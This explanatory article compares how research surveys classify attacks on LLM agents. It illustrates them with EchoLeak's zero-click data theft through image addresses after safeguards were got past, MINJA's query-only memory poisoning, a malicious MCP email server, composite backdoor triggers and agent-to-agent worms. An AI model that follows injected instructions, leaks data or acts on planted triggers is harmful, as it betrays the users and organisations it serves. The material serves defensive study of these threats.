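# How academic surveys classify security threats to language-model agents

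## Agents, attacks and what a threat taxonomy is for

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is software in which an LLM plans and takes actions through tools, usually over several steps. It may search the web, read mail, edit files or run code. Agents are open to attacks that a plain chatbot is not, and between 2024 and 2026 researchers published many surveys that collect these attacks and sort them into categories. A threat taxonomy is a set of such categories with a stated principle for the sorting.

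Researchers have not settled on one principle for classifying threats to agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by what the attacker can reach. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts them by layer of the software and by how long they take to work. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) labels each threat along several dimensions at once. An earlier survey by Deng and colleagues started from four gaps in knowledge.

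### One pass of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to answer the latest message from a supplier. The agent's software first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the working environment and, at the end, the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as one to fetch the supplier's message. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

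Planning happens in the model's part of the cycle. Kim and colleagues distinguish a planner, which splits the task into steps, from an actor, which carries out each step; in simple agents, one model does both jobs. Many agents also have a memory that outlasts the task. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which the software stores past requests together with the reasoning that followed them. When a new request arrives, the software looks up the few most similar records and puts them into the prompt as worked examples. For the supplier's message, an example might show how the agent handled the same supplier last month.

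Many tools come from outside the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which restricts the tool's permissions. Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox tools from MCP servers, so they must provide their own safeguards.

A manipulated answer from a plain chatbot usually has no further effect until a person acts on it. In an agent, according to Baek and colleagues, a bad input alters the reasoning, and the resulting decision changes the memory or calls a tool. The tool then changes something in the outside world, and the agent reads that change on a later pass.

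### Why any text can act as an instruction

When the model runs, the developer's rules, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the supplier's message and the old memory records are all parts of one text. Codex labels parts of the prompt with roles, in a fixed order of priority, so that a developer's instruction should outweigh a user's. These labels influence the model but don't guarantee that it will follow that order.

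In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the input as data whatever it contains. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates data from instructions. In his example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate submits a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve it.

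Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, mark outside text as untrusted, or scan for suspicious content. David C thinks these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed, and that the flaw may never go away. He prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy". The term adapts "confused deputy" from older security writing, where it means a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. On this view, a hard limit on what the system can do after it has been tricked is better protection.

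### The basic attacks

Six terms recur in the literature.

- Direct prompt injection places harmful instructions in the input that a user gives the agent. The attacker may be the user, or someone who controls part of what an innocent user passes on.
- Indirect prompt injection hides the instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, document or email. The attacker needs no access to the agent at all.
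- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its own safety rules. It works on plain chatbots too.
- Memory poisoning plants false or harmful entries in the store that an agent consults later.
- Tool poisoning puts harmful instructions or code into a tool, or into the description of it that the agent reads.
- A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when a trigger is present, for instance a particular phrase.

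These terms are useful, but they do not form a taxonomy because they describe different aspects of an attack. "Indirect prompt injection" refers to how the attack enters, "memory poisoning" to where it persists, and "jailbreak" to what the attacker achieves. One attack can therefore be both an indirect prompt injection and a memory poisoning. Chu describes an agent that retrieves a crafted document during a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later.

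### Three test cases

Three attacks are good tests of any set of categories because they differ in who the attacker is, how the harm enters the system and whether it appears in the model's input.

The email case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025, and one of them, Ravia (2025), gives the original account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) set out the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. The attacker is an outsider who cannot use Copilot but can email an employee, and who wants the company's internal data.

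The attack was contained in the text of the email, with no malware attached. Later, the employee asks Copilot a work question. Copilot searches the mailbox and files and retrieves the outsider's email along with internal documents. The email contains instructions, phrased as if for its human recipient, and the model follows them by picking out sensitive information and putting it in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loads the image automatically, without a click, and the request for the image carries the data out. To make this work, Ravia's group got past a classifier for injected prompts, a filter for outside links, a policy on which sites the page may load from, and Copilot's practice of citing the emails it draws on.

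Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. Both ratings are for an attack over the network that needs no privileges and no action by the user. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was in real use, but the phrase could mislead about the harm, because the exploit was a researchers' demonstration against a live system and Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers. Copilot is a borderline agent. It could not send an email on its own, and Ravia describes it as a chatbot that retrieves documents. It qualifies if retrieval counts as an action, as it does for Kim and colleagues, who list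 retrieval tools beside tools that change things.

MINJA, the memory case, is a research attack by Dong and colleagues. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the replies, and cannot interfere with other users' queries. Earlier work on poisoned memory had assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory store. The goal of MINJA is to make the agent confuse two things when a later user asks about one of them. In the medical version, a request for one patient's prescription returns another patient's.

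The attacker asks a normal question about the victim's subject and adds a false claim that redirects the agent to the wrong subject. The agent uses the false claim in its reasoning, and the software saves the question and the reasoning as a record of past work. The attacker repeats this, removing more of the false claim from the question each time, until the memory holds innocent-looking questions paired with corrupted reasoning. When the victim asks a similar question, the software retrieves those records as examples and the model imitates them.

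Dong and colleagues tried this attack on a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent. The agents ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries planted a record, and 76.8% of the victims' later queries produced the corrupted reasoning. The second rate ranged from 57.0% on one hospital dataset to 98.9% for one version of the shopping agent.

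The figures depend on the set-up. All users shared one memory, which Dong and colleagues call common practice. They argue that where memories are separate, an attacker could still hijack an account. The memories were also tiny, starting empty or with four records, and the experimenters mixed in 30 to 50 harmless queries. As the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, success on one hospital dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, while on the other hospital dataset and the shopping agent it stayed above 80%. No one knows what would happen in a memory with many thousands of records. All the evidence for MINJA comes from experiments, and it has no known victims.

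The tool-server case did involve a malicious release to the public. In September 2025 a developer published a package called "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry from which programmers download code. The package was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, an email service for companies. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's genuine project of the same name. For 15 versions the package worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 contained one extra line, which sent a blind copy of every email to the developer.

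Postmark has confirmed the impersonation and the copying, and says its own services were unaffected. A public database entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also dates the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove the copies already on people's machines.

The model never received a harmful instruction. It called the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it and returned a success message. The copying took place in the tool's code, where it wasn't visible to the model. Postmark and Koi both call the extra line a backdoor, in the older sense of hidden code in a program, which doesn't involve the training of a model.

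The size of the theft is unknown. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day but described the figure as a guess. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, counted those as 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, an email-security vendor, puts the downloads at 1,643 in total. Koi also describes a tool that had slowly become part of developers' daily work, which doesn't fit well with the dates in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). That report dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, only two days later.

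### What to ask of a taxonomy

A sound taxonomy divides its subject by one principle. If some categories describe how an attack enters and others describe what it damages, the same attack will fit in two categories, as the poisoned web document did. Baek and colleagues object that any single principle leaves out part of an attack on an agent. An attack can enter at one trust boundary (a point where information or authority passes between parties that should not fully trust each other), corrupt the agent's state somewhere else and do its damage in a third place. They propose classifying attacks along several dimensions at once, which still follows the rule if each dimension uses only one principle.

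The categories should also cover the whole field, but surveys draw its boundaries differently. Kim and colleagues leave out attacks that extract information from a model's internals because they consider these no worse in an agent. Baek and colleagues leave out jailbreaks that have no specific connection with agents. A missing category may therefore be an oversight or a decision about scope. Adding a category called "other" completes the coverage but doesn't describe the attacks placed in it.

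Categories that do not overlap are useful in practice because their counts add up to the total. Chu places some papers in more than one cell of the grid, so the 116 papers have 144 placements, and a percentage taken from the grid is a share of placements rather than of papers. Baek and colleagues also allow several labels, because they want to show how one threat affects several parts.

A classification scheme can also be tested by whether two people who apply it separately get the same result. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two coders who agree on 80% of papers, when chance alone would give 50%, score 0.6. Chu did all the coding alone, reports no such test, and warns that no single cell count is reliable to better than one paper either way. There is reason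 to expect disagreement even over basic terms, since Reddy and Gujral give a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak as an example of prompt injection, while stricter writers would distinguish the two.

Finally, a taxonomy should serve its stated purpose, and different purposes call for different categories. Chu complains that sorting by type of attack gives little help in deciding where to place defences. A numerical manipulation of the model's input and a poisoned document in memory both count as "adversarial inputs", but the first calls for a defence in the model and the second for one in the memory software. Ravia wants finer categories for the same reason. Programmers had long spoken of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, but the narrower notion of a stack overflow led to a specific and effective defence.

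Someone counting research papers would prefer a single label for EchoLeak, while someone placing defences needs to know about all the safeguards that failed, and someone listing risks needs a name that colleagues will recognise. But a recognisable name can suggest the wrong remedy. EchoLeak's official entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), in the copy kept by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives its type as command injection. The standard remedy for ordinary command injection is to keep commands and data apart, which David C says a language model cannot do.

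## Classifying by part of the agent and by knowledge gap

Perhaps the most obvious way to sort attacks on an agent is by the part of the agent they concern. In *AI Agents Under Threat*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this with a tree of six parts. They also named four "knowledge gaps", unsolved problems that they believe make agents vulnerable, and tied each part to one of the gaps. Later papers have borrowed the parts, the gaps or both. The parts are more useful than the gaps, although neither assigns every attack to exactly one category.

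### The six parts

The taxonomy first separates what happens inside one agent ("intra-execution") from the agent's dealings with anything else ("interaction"). Inside the agent are perception, the brain and action. Perception turns the input into a prompt. The brain is the language model, which reasons about the task and plans the steps. Action means calling tools. Outside the agent are the environment, other agents and memory.

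Deng and colleagues list direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks as threats to perception. A direct injection may attempt goal hijacking, which replaces the agent's instructions with the attacker's, or prompt leaking, which gets the agent to reveal its developer's instructions. The survey attributes injection to the model's inability to tell the developer's instructions from the user's input, and jailbreaking to the fact that a user's instructions can mislead the model into breaking its own rules.

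The list of threats to the brain contains backdoors and three problems that need no attacker: misalignment, hallucination and faulty planning. Backdoors are an older kind of attack, but agents give them more places to act. In a plain model, the trigger has to be in the input and the damage in the output, whereas an agent goes through many steps in between. Citing work by Yang and colleagues, Deng and colleagues explain that the trigger can be in an intermediate result, and that the backdoor can change how the agent reaches an answer while leaving the answer correct. For example, an agent might edit a picture properly but always use the program that the attacker prefers. Known defences, such as cleaning the training data or removing suspicious neurons, act only on the model and don't cover these steps.

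Threats to action have two further branches. Agent-to-tool threats arise in the messages between the agent and a tool. The model may request a risky command without the user's permission, or the user's data may leak to another company along with a tool's results. Supply chain threats arise in the tool itself, because it has an ordinary software flaw or someone has compromised it.

Deng and colleagues discuss four kinds of environment: simulated worlds, the setting in which developers build and test an agent, the system that allocates computing power, and the physical world. Their category does not include web pages or mailboxes. A developer who rents a model from another company has to trust that it contains no backdoor. An attacker can overload a system that sets no limit on each agent's use of resources, or feed false signals to a robot's sensors.

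Threats from other agents depend on whether the agents cooperate or compete. Cooperating agents can pass on one another's mistakes, collude in secret or spread a worm. Cohen and colleagues built such a worm, Morris II, whose malicious prompt copies itself from agent to agent. Competing agents may deceive one another to gain an advantage.

Memory is either short-term, which lasts for the current session, or long-term, which is usually a database that the software searches by similarity. The threats to short-term memory are mostly limitations, such as running out of room or several agents holding different versions of the same facts. Long-term memory can be poisoned or stolen. In one experiment that Deng and colleagues cite, an attack that added five poisoned texts to a database of a million succeeded 90% of the time. That attacker could write directly to the database, which the attacker in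 MINJA, the memory case, cannot do.

### The four gaps

The table gives the four gaps in Deng and colleagues' own words, with the parts to which they tie each one.

| Knowledge gap | Parts of the tree |
|---|---|
| 1. Unpredictability of multi-step user inputs | Perception |
| 2. Complexity in internal executions | Brain and action |
| 3. Variability of operational environments | Environment |
| 4. Interactions with untrusted external entities | Other agents and memory |

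Gap 1 concerns users, who guide a task at the start and through later feedback. They may describe what they want poorly, which can set off a chain of unintended reactions, or they may be malicious. Gap 2 is that much of an agent's work, from reformatting the prompt to planning and using tools, happens in states that are hard to observe, so security problems are discovered late. Gap 3 is that developers build, deploy and run agents in different environments, where the agents' behaviour may vary. For instance, an agent might run code on a remote server and do damage there. Gap 4 is that current designs treat tools and other agents as trustworthy. Deng and colleagues give indirect prompt injection as an example.

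The knowledge gaps mostly explain why threats are hard to handle. A category needs a rule for deciding whether a given attack belongs to it, and "hard to observe" is a poor rule. It helps explain why a backdoor, a bad plan, a compromised tool or a poisoned memory can go unnoticed, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Gap 4 comes closest to being a category, since a reader can check whether any attack came through something the agent wrongly trusted. Gap 1 covers both malicious and careless users, who call for quite different treatment.

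Overlap between the gaps is also a problem if they are categories, but not if they are explanations. For example, a malicious web page exploits misplaced trust, and its effect on the model's reasoning is hard to see, so gaps 2 and 4 both help explain the danger.

Deng and colleagues nevertheless use the four gaps as categories. They describe the risk sources in their main table as grouped by gap, and they match each part of the agent with only one gap. This leads to contradictions. Gap 4 is about tools as much as other agents, but tools belong to action, which goes with gap 2. Their cited example for gap 4, Greshake and colleagues (2023), appears in the table under perception, which goes with gap 1, the unpredictability of user inputs, even though the attacker in this kind of attack is typically not the user.

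### Where the agent ends

Memory looks like part of the agent, but Deng and colleagues place it outside because, they say, most memory-related security risks come from retrieving external resources. This reason is about risk rather than how agents are built. It suits a database of documents that other people write and the agent only reads, but is less suited to a record of the agent's own past work, which they also count as memory, since they mention insights from previous interactions.

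He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent*, define the agent differently. Their agent has three essential components (the language model, the instructions and an interface) and four optional ones (personality, tools, knowledge and memory). Knowledge is information the agent can look up, and memory is what it has kept from past interactions, so the documents and the record of past work are separate parts of the agent.

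*Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) classifies memory, tools, other agents and the environment as external entities. A malicious tool is therefore an external threat in this scheme but an internal one in Deng and colleagues' scheme. Poisoned memory is external in both, but would have to be classified as internal in He and colleagues' scheme. Any claim that most threats to agents are internal, or that most are external, depends on where a survey draws the boundary of the agent.

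He and colleagues do not use their seven components to sort threats. They first separate the threats that an agent inherits from its language model, such as jailbreaks, from threats specific to agents. For the agent-specific threats they take their cue from a workflow of thought, action and perception, which looks much like the inside half of the tree. But the resulting categories don't match the stages:

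- Knowledge poisoning contaminates the training data or the knowledge base.
- Output manipulation interferes with the agent's thought and perception so as to change the final output.
- Functional manipulation exploits tools and interfaces, for example to steal data or run malicious code.

These names follow different principles. Knowledge is what an attacker corrupts, whereas output is where an effect appears, so a poisoned knowledge base that leads to a false answer fits both. The inherited group is more useful because it identifies threats that would exist even without tools or memory. Its boundary is unclear, however, as He and colleagues recognise, because an agent inherits jailbreaks from its model, but one bad response can then influence the agent's later decisions and actions.

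They also treat the environment and other agents, along with humans, as things that a compromised agent may harm. Deng and colleagues' tree uses the same two terms for places where threats arise, so two surveys can put different material under the heading "environment".

### The tree against its own table

Deng and colleagues list the papers they survey in a table, with one row per paper and a column for the part of the agent where the risk arises. If the parts are good categories, similar attacks should be listed under the same part.

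Indirect prompt injection fails this test because it appears under both perception and action. The table lists Greshake and colleagues' paper under perception, but puts WIPI, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, under action, along with an injection through the transcripts of YouTube videos. The text also discusses indirect injection twice, once as a threat to perception and once as a supply chain threat to action, and mentions WIPI both times. The table labels the attacker a "malicious data provider" in Greshake and colleagues' row and a "malicious user" in WIPI's.

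Either placement is defensible. The attack could belong under perception, since the hidden instruction takes effect when the model reads it as part of the prompt, or under action, since the agent reads it only because a tool fetched the page. But Deng and colleagues say they identify threats by the position of the source, which supports neither placement. The source of a poisoned web page is outside the agent, so the attack should fall in the interaction half of the tree. That half has no place for web pages, though, because its environment category covers simulations, test set-ups, computing resources and physical devices.

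Several papers also have more than one row:

| Paper | Parts under which it appears |
|---|---|
| Agent Smith, a jailbreak that spreads between agents | Perception; other agents |
| Geiping and colleagues, on forcing models into chosen behaviour | Perception; environment |
| ToolEmu, a simulator for testing risky tool use | Brain; action |
| Pan and colleagues, on misinformation | Environment; other agents |
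| Morris II, the worm | Perception; other agents; memory |

Some of this repetition is informative. Agent Smith requires jailbreaking one agent and then reaching the others, so two labels describe it better than one. But the repetition means that the rows, like the cells of Chu's grid, don't add up to a count of papers. Other repetitions look like mistakes. ToolEmu appears once under its own name and once under its first author's, as if it were two works. Two of the three Morris II rows are listed under someone else's name, and only the reference number connects them to the worm.

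The table has more than twenty rows each for perception and the brain, and only four for action. Part of the difference comes from how attacks are classified, since those that arrive in a tool's results can go under perception. The small number of action rows therefore doesn't show that few researchers have studied attacks through tools. Independently of the count, Deng and colleagues say that work on defending the tool supply chain is rare.

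### Attacks that cross several parts

Gan and colleagues argue that schemes like this one cannot accurately place a threat that spans several modules or stages. For example, privacy leakage may start from what a language model has memorised and become visible only in the output. Goal hijacking can happen when the agent takes in a user's request or when it reads external data.

In making this case, they describe the four gaps as four stages: perception, internal execution, action in the environment, and interaction with untrusted external entities. This differs somewhat from what Deng and colleagues wrote, because it turns a gap about unpredictable users into a step in the agent's work and moves action from gap 2 to gap 3. The objection still applies to the tree, since some of its parts do behave like stages.

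A chart by Gan and colleagues suggests that few threats are confined to one part of an agent. It compares ten threats with six features of agents, including memory, tool use and inputs from several sources, and has a tick wherever they found research connecting a threat with a feature. Goal hijacking has all six ticks and jailbreaking has five. Only two threats, model extraction and memorisation of training data, have a single tick. This is only limited evidence, because some of the features aren't parts (one is interaction over many rounds) and a tick shows that somebody has studied a connection, not how serious it is.

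Their two examples are weaker evidence against the tree than they seem. "Privacy leakage" is a result and "goal hijacking" is an aim, and neither has to belong to a single part of a system. Classifying by part can still be useful when attackers can reach the same goal through different parts. Indirect prompt injection is stronger evidence against the tree, because it is a way of getting in, which a scheme based on parts should be able to locate, and Deng and colleagues located it in two places.

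The tree helps a builder see where a control could go, because it labels threats by part of the agent. Gan and colleagues concede that such schemes clearly show the sources of attacks. Their own scheme sorts threats by whether they come from the inputs, the model or both, which is less help in deciding where to put a filter. Deng and colleagues propose inspecting input better to protect perception, and auditing tool use more strictly. Knowing where a control could go does not make it effective, though. They report that Maatphor, a program that helps defenders by generating variants of known injections, succeeds only 60% of the time. PrivacyAsst, which protects users' data during tool use, needed 1,100 times the computation of a standard agent and still could not fully prevent the disclosure of identities.

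Dividing an agent into parts can also determine who is responsible for defending each one. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, borrow the terms perception and brain from Deng and colleagues, though they treat reasoning and planning as separate components. Their defences cover perception, reasoning and planning, but they leave external tools to ordinary application security practices: code reviews, penetration tests and monitoring.

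This only works if the parts are separate in the software, and often they aren't. Mudryi and colleagues found that Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, handles perception, reasoning and planning in a single pass. Some commercial agents appear to use a smaller model for perception, but their code is closed and the evidence comes from published descriptions and demonstrations. When one model does everything in one pass, "perception" and "brain" describe the same computation, so a builder can't put a filter between them.

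Builders can, however, create the missing boundary. Mudryi and colleagues describe a design that divides the agent into a planner, which sees only trusted inputs, and an executor, which handles untrusted data. A security monitor controls what passes between them. They cite a benchmark in which this design reduced the success rate of prompt injection to zero while the agent kept its normal functions. But they also call the approach more theoretical than the others, and a benchmark covers only the attacks its designers included. Even so, dividing an agent into parts may itself be a defence if the software enforces the division.

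Much of the disagreement goes away if an attack can have several labels, and the tree structure is no reason to expect each attack to have only one correct label. Builders need to know every part of the agent that an attack passes through, because each control acts at only one point on that path.

### The three test cases in the tree

Placing the three test cases means applying definitions from the surveys by Deng, He and Gan to attacks that came after those surveys.

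EchoLeak, the email case, fits three of Deng and colleagues' six parts. The outsider's email enters the prompt as external context, which makes it an indirect injection and a threat to perception. Copilot fetched the email with a retrieval tool, so the attack could also go under action, beside WIPI. The email was also in a store that the assistant searches, much like the poisoned database that Deng and colleagues discuss under long-term memory, where Morris II extracts private information.

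How EchoLeak got data out is harder to classify than how it got in, because the tree has no part for output. The stolen data left in the address of an image in Copilot's answer. Deng and colleagues do count the final answer as a stage of action, but the threat they describe there is that someone intercepts the results of normal tool use. Of the four safeguards that the researchers got past, the classifier for injected prompts examined the input, and the other three concerned the answer and the page that displayed it. A builder who classified EchoLeak only under perception would therefore have strengthened just one of the four.

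MINJA fits easily under memory, but its knowledge gap is harder to assign. Memory belongs to gap 4, interactions with untrusted external entities, yet the attack involved no external document or service. The attacker was a user typing questions over several turns, which matches the description of gap 1 almost word for word. Deng and colleagues place the usual risk in retrieving external resources, but here the agent retrieved its own past work. A team that took gap 4 literally might inspect every incoming document and never check the records that the agent itself writes.

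The Postmark impostor, the tool-server case, is the easiest of the three to classify. The harm was in the tool's code, which Deng and colleagues cover under supply chain threats to action. They expect a compromised tool to produce undesirable observations and answers, but this one returned nothing unusual. Any control that watched only what the agent read and wrote would have missed it.

| Case | Part in Deng and colleagues' tree | Gap for that part | Gap whose wording fits best | Category in He and colleagues |
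|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Perception, action or memory | 1, 2 or 4 | 4 | Output or functional manipulation |
| MINJA | Memory | 4 | 1 | Knowledge poisoning, loosely |
| Postmark impostor | Action | 2 | 4 | Functional manipulation |

The tree gives a usable answer for MINJA and the Postmark impostor, but in both cases it attaches the wrong knowledge gap to the part of the agent. For EchoLeak, the parts suggest three gaps, only one of which fits by its wording. The categories of He and colleagues fit the Postmark impostor exactly. They fit MINJA less well, because He and colleagues treat knowledge and memory as separate components and describe the poisoner as the agent's creator, who deliberately adds the malicious data. EchoLeak again falls under two categories, because the attacker manipulated the output but did so to steal data, which He and colleagues list under functional manipulation.

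### How later papers reuse the gaps

Mudryi and colleagues use two of the four gaps, crediting Deng and colleagues, to explain initial access, the attacks that first give an outsider a foothold in a browsing agent. They write that these attacks come mainly from the unpredictability of users' inputs and from untrusted external entities. They number these gaps 1 and 2, so their "gap 2" is gap 4 in Deng and colleagues' list.

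Their main example of an untrusted entity is the content of a web page. This follows the wording of the original gap and ignores its link to memory and other agents, which makes it more sensible. They use the gaps only as explanations, and sort defences by whether they act on the prompt, the model or the whole system. They also remark that the two gaps work together to give attackers more ways in, which is not a problem if the gaps are treated as causes.

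In September 2026 the whole set of gaps reappeared in Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, with nearly the same names and different contents.

| Gap | Deng and colleagues | Mostafavi |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User inputs | Vague requests and malicious users | Gradual drift over a conversation, automated jailbreaks, goal hijacking |
| 2. Internal complexity | Hidden states, from formatting the prompt to using tools | Errors and backdoors in the model's reasoning, which compound from step to step |
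| 3. Environments | Inconsistent behaviour in different settings | Escapes from a sandbox, exhaustion of resources, tricking a server into making requests for the attacker |
| 4. External entities | Tools and other agents that designs wrongly trust | Web pages, outside service providers, MCP servers, databases and other agents |

Some of the changes only bring the list up to date, such as by covering MCP, which appeared in late 2024, after Deng and colleagues had finished collecting papers. Others change what a gap is. "Complexity in internal executions" has become complexity of "internal cognitive reasoning", which leaves out the tools, and a gap about varying behaviour has become a list of attacks on servers and sandboxes. Because the gaps now name attacks, they look more like categories, but they explain less. For example, differences in how an agent behaves in different places don't explain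 why an attacker can exhaust its computing budget.

Mostafavi also keeps the tree, with the same inside and outside division and six parts, but improves the environment category. It now includes the open web, local files, email inboxes and outside services, and Mostafavi moves indirect prompt injection there from perception. This placement follows Deng and colleagues' stated rule of sorting by source better than their own did. EchoLeak also fits much better, since Mostafavi's environment category describes the same kind of data theft through an image address.

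The gaps still don't match the parts of the agent. Indirect injection is under gap 4 in Mostafavi's introduction but under environment, the subject of gap 3, in the threat analysis. Malicious MCP servers are also in gap 4 at first but later come under action, as the Postmark impostor would. Memory is one of five elements in the formal definition of an agent, but the threat analysis treats it as an external entity.

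Mostafavi does not connect the gaps with their origin, and none of the 206 entries in the reference list is for Deng and colleagues' survey. The comparison with related work includes a "Deng et al.", but this is a different Deng, and the paper is about Mind2Web, a collection of tasks for testing agents on websites. The four gaps have matching names in the 2024 and 2026 surveys, which makes a common source far more likely than two independent findings. Their second appearance therefore adds little evidence that these are the right four.

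## Classifying by attack technique

Other surveys classify attacks by technique, regardless of which part of the agent they affect. *From prompt injections to protocol exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues more than thirty techniques and groups them into four domains. The catalogue is easy to search because most of the techniques have names that engineers already use, though the domains are less neatly divided.

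| Domain | Attacks in it | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, adversarial and evasion attacks | The attacker tampers with text, code, images or sound before the model processes it |
| Model compromise | Backdoors, data poisoning, memory poisoning | The effect outlasts a single query |
| System and privacy attacks | Extraction of private data, attacks on groups of agents, social engineering | The attack exploits the wider system or exposes its data |
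| Protocol vulnerabilities | Weaknesses in MCP and in Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard by which agents find each other and hand over tasks | The attack goes through the connections between agents and tools |

Only input manipulation is clearly something an attacker does. Model compromise is defined by how long the effect lasts, privacy by what the victim loses, and protocol vulnerabilities by where the weakness is. "Model compromise" is also a misleading name, because the domain includes MINJA, a memory attack that leaves the model unchanged and corrupts only the records the software retrieves.

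The protocol domain repeats much of the other three. Its list of attacks on MCP includes prompt injection, backdoors and data poisoning, and its list for A2A includes MINJA again. The additions are mostly familiar network attacks, such as stealing an access token or registering a fake agent.

### Formal definitions and validation

Ferrag and colleagues also set out to give each category a mathematical formulation. They define the input for a jailbreak as

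T = {Tᵢ = ⟨Jᵢ, Qᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, …, n

Here Qᵢ is a malicious question that the target model, M, should refuse, and Jᵢ is a jailbreak prompt meant to overcome the refusal. The angle brackets show that the two are combined into one input, Tᵢ, and T is the full set of n inputs that the attacker gives M. The attacker wants most of the responses to be harmful.

This clearly specifies what goes into the model but does not define what counts as harmful. It also has no symbol for a tool or an action, so it does not distinguish a jailbroken agent from a jailbroken chatbot. It could therefore miss the harm when an agent deletes a customer's files but gives a polite answer.

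The formula for a composite backdoor, an attack by Huang and colleagues, is more informative. It splits the prompt into components p₁ to pₙ and gives each its own trigger, δ₁ to δₙ. The poisoned prompt is

p₊ = {h₁(p₁, δ₁), …, hₙ(pₙ, δₙ)}

where hᵢ is the operation that inserts a trigger into its component. The attacker trains the model to answer clean prompts correctly and to give the attacker's answer only when every trigger is present. In one experiment with the LLaMA-7B model, poisoning 3% of the training samples was enough for a 100% success rate. The definition has a practical consequence for testers, since trying the triggers one at a time would reveal nothing.

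Ferrag and colleagues say that they validated their framework through expert review and by matching it with real incidents and public vulnerability records. Matching can show that the framework has categories for known flaws, but not that two people would put the same flaw in the same category. The public records don't resolve this either, because they use their own types, such as "command injection" for EchoLeak.

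### Where three surveys draw the lines

In *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) use five categories: prompt injection and jailbreaks; autonomous cyber-exploitation and tool abuse; multi-agent and protocol-level threats; interface and environment risks; and governance and autonomy concerns. They state that the categories can overlap and that they place each attack by its "primary distinguishing properties". Deciding which property is primary takes a good deal of judgement.

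Their treatment of prompt injection is better organised. They classify each attack by route (direct or indirect), intention (deliberate or accidental) and medium (text, images and video, or sound). A hidden instruction in a photograph on a web page, for example, is indirect, deliberate and image-based, so nobody has to choose between those labels.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of more than 150 papers that covers threats, defences and applications. Applications here are uses of agents for security work, such as finding and repairing software flaws. The survey divides threats into five classes of attack: injection, poisoning and extraction, jailbreaks, agent manipulation, and red-teaming. Red-teaming is an odd fit because it means attacking a system to test it, and a tester may use any of the other four.

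Putting the three subjects side by side helps show where defences are missing. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that agents are under-defended against the poisoning of retrieval stores, the document collections they search. But applications and threats are hard to separate. Agent-in-the-Middle, an attack that intercepts and alters messages between agents, appears under both, credited to a different paper each time.

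The three surveys disagree most visibly about memory poisoning. Ferrag and colleagues put MINJA, a memory-poisoning attack, under model compromise, while Shahriar and colleagues discuss it first as an injection attack and, a few paragraphs later, as a poisoning attack. Chhabra and colleagues introduce memory poisoning as an agent-specific attack separate from prompt injection, though none of their five category names refers to memory. Each choice is reasonable, because the attack enters as text, corrupts a store and has lasting effects, and the surveys classify it by different steps.

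Goal hijacking raises a similar problem. A 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro showed that simple handwritten inputs could divert GPT-3 from its instructions. The first survey classifies this attack by its means, as direct prompt injection, while Shahriar's classifies it by its aim, as agent manipulation.

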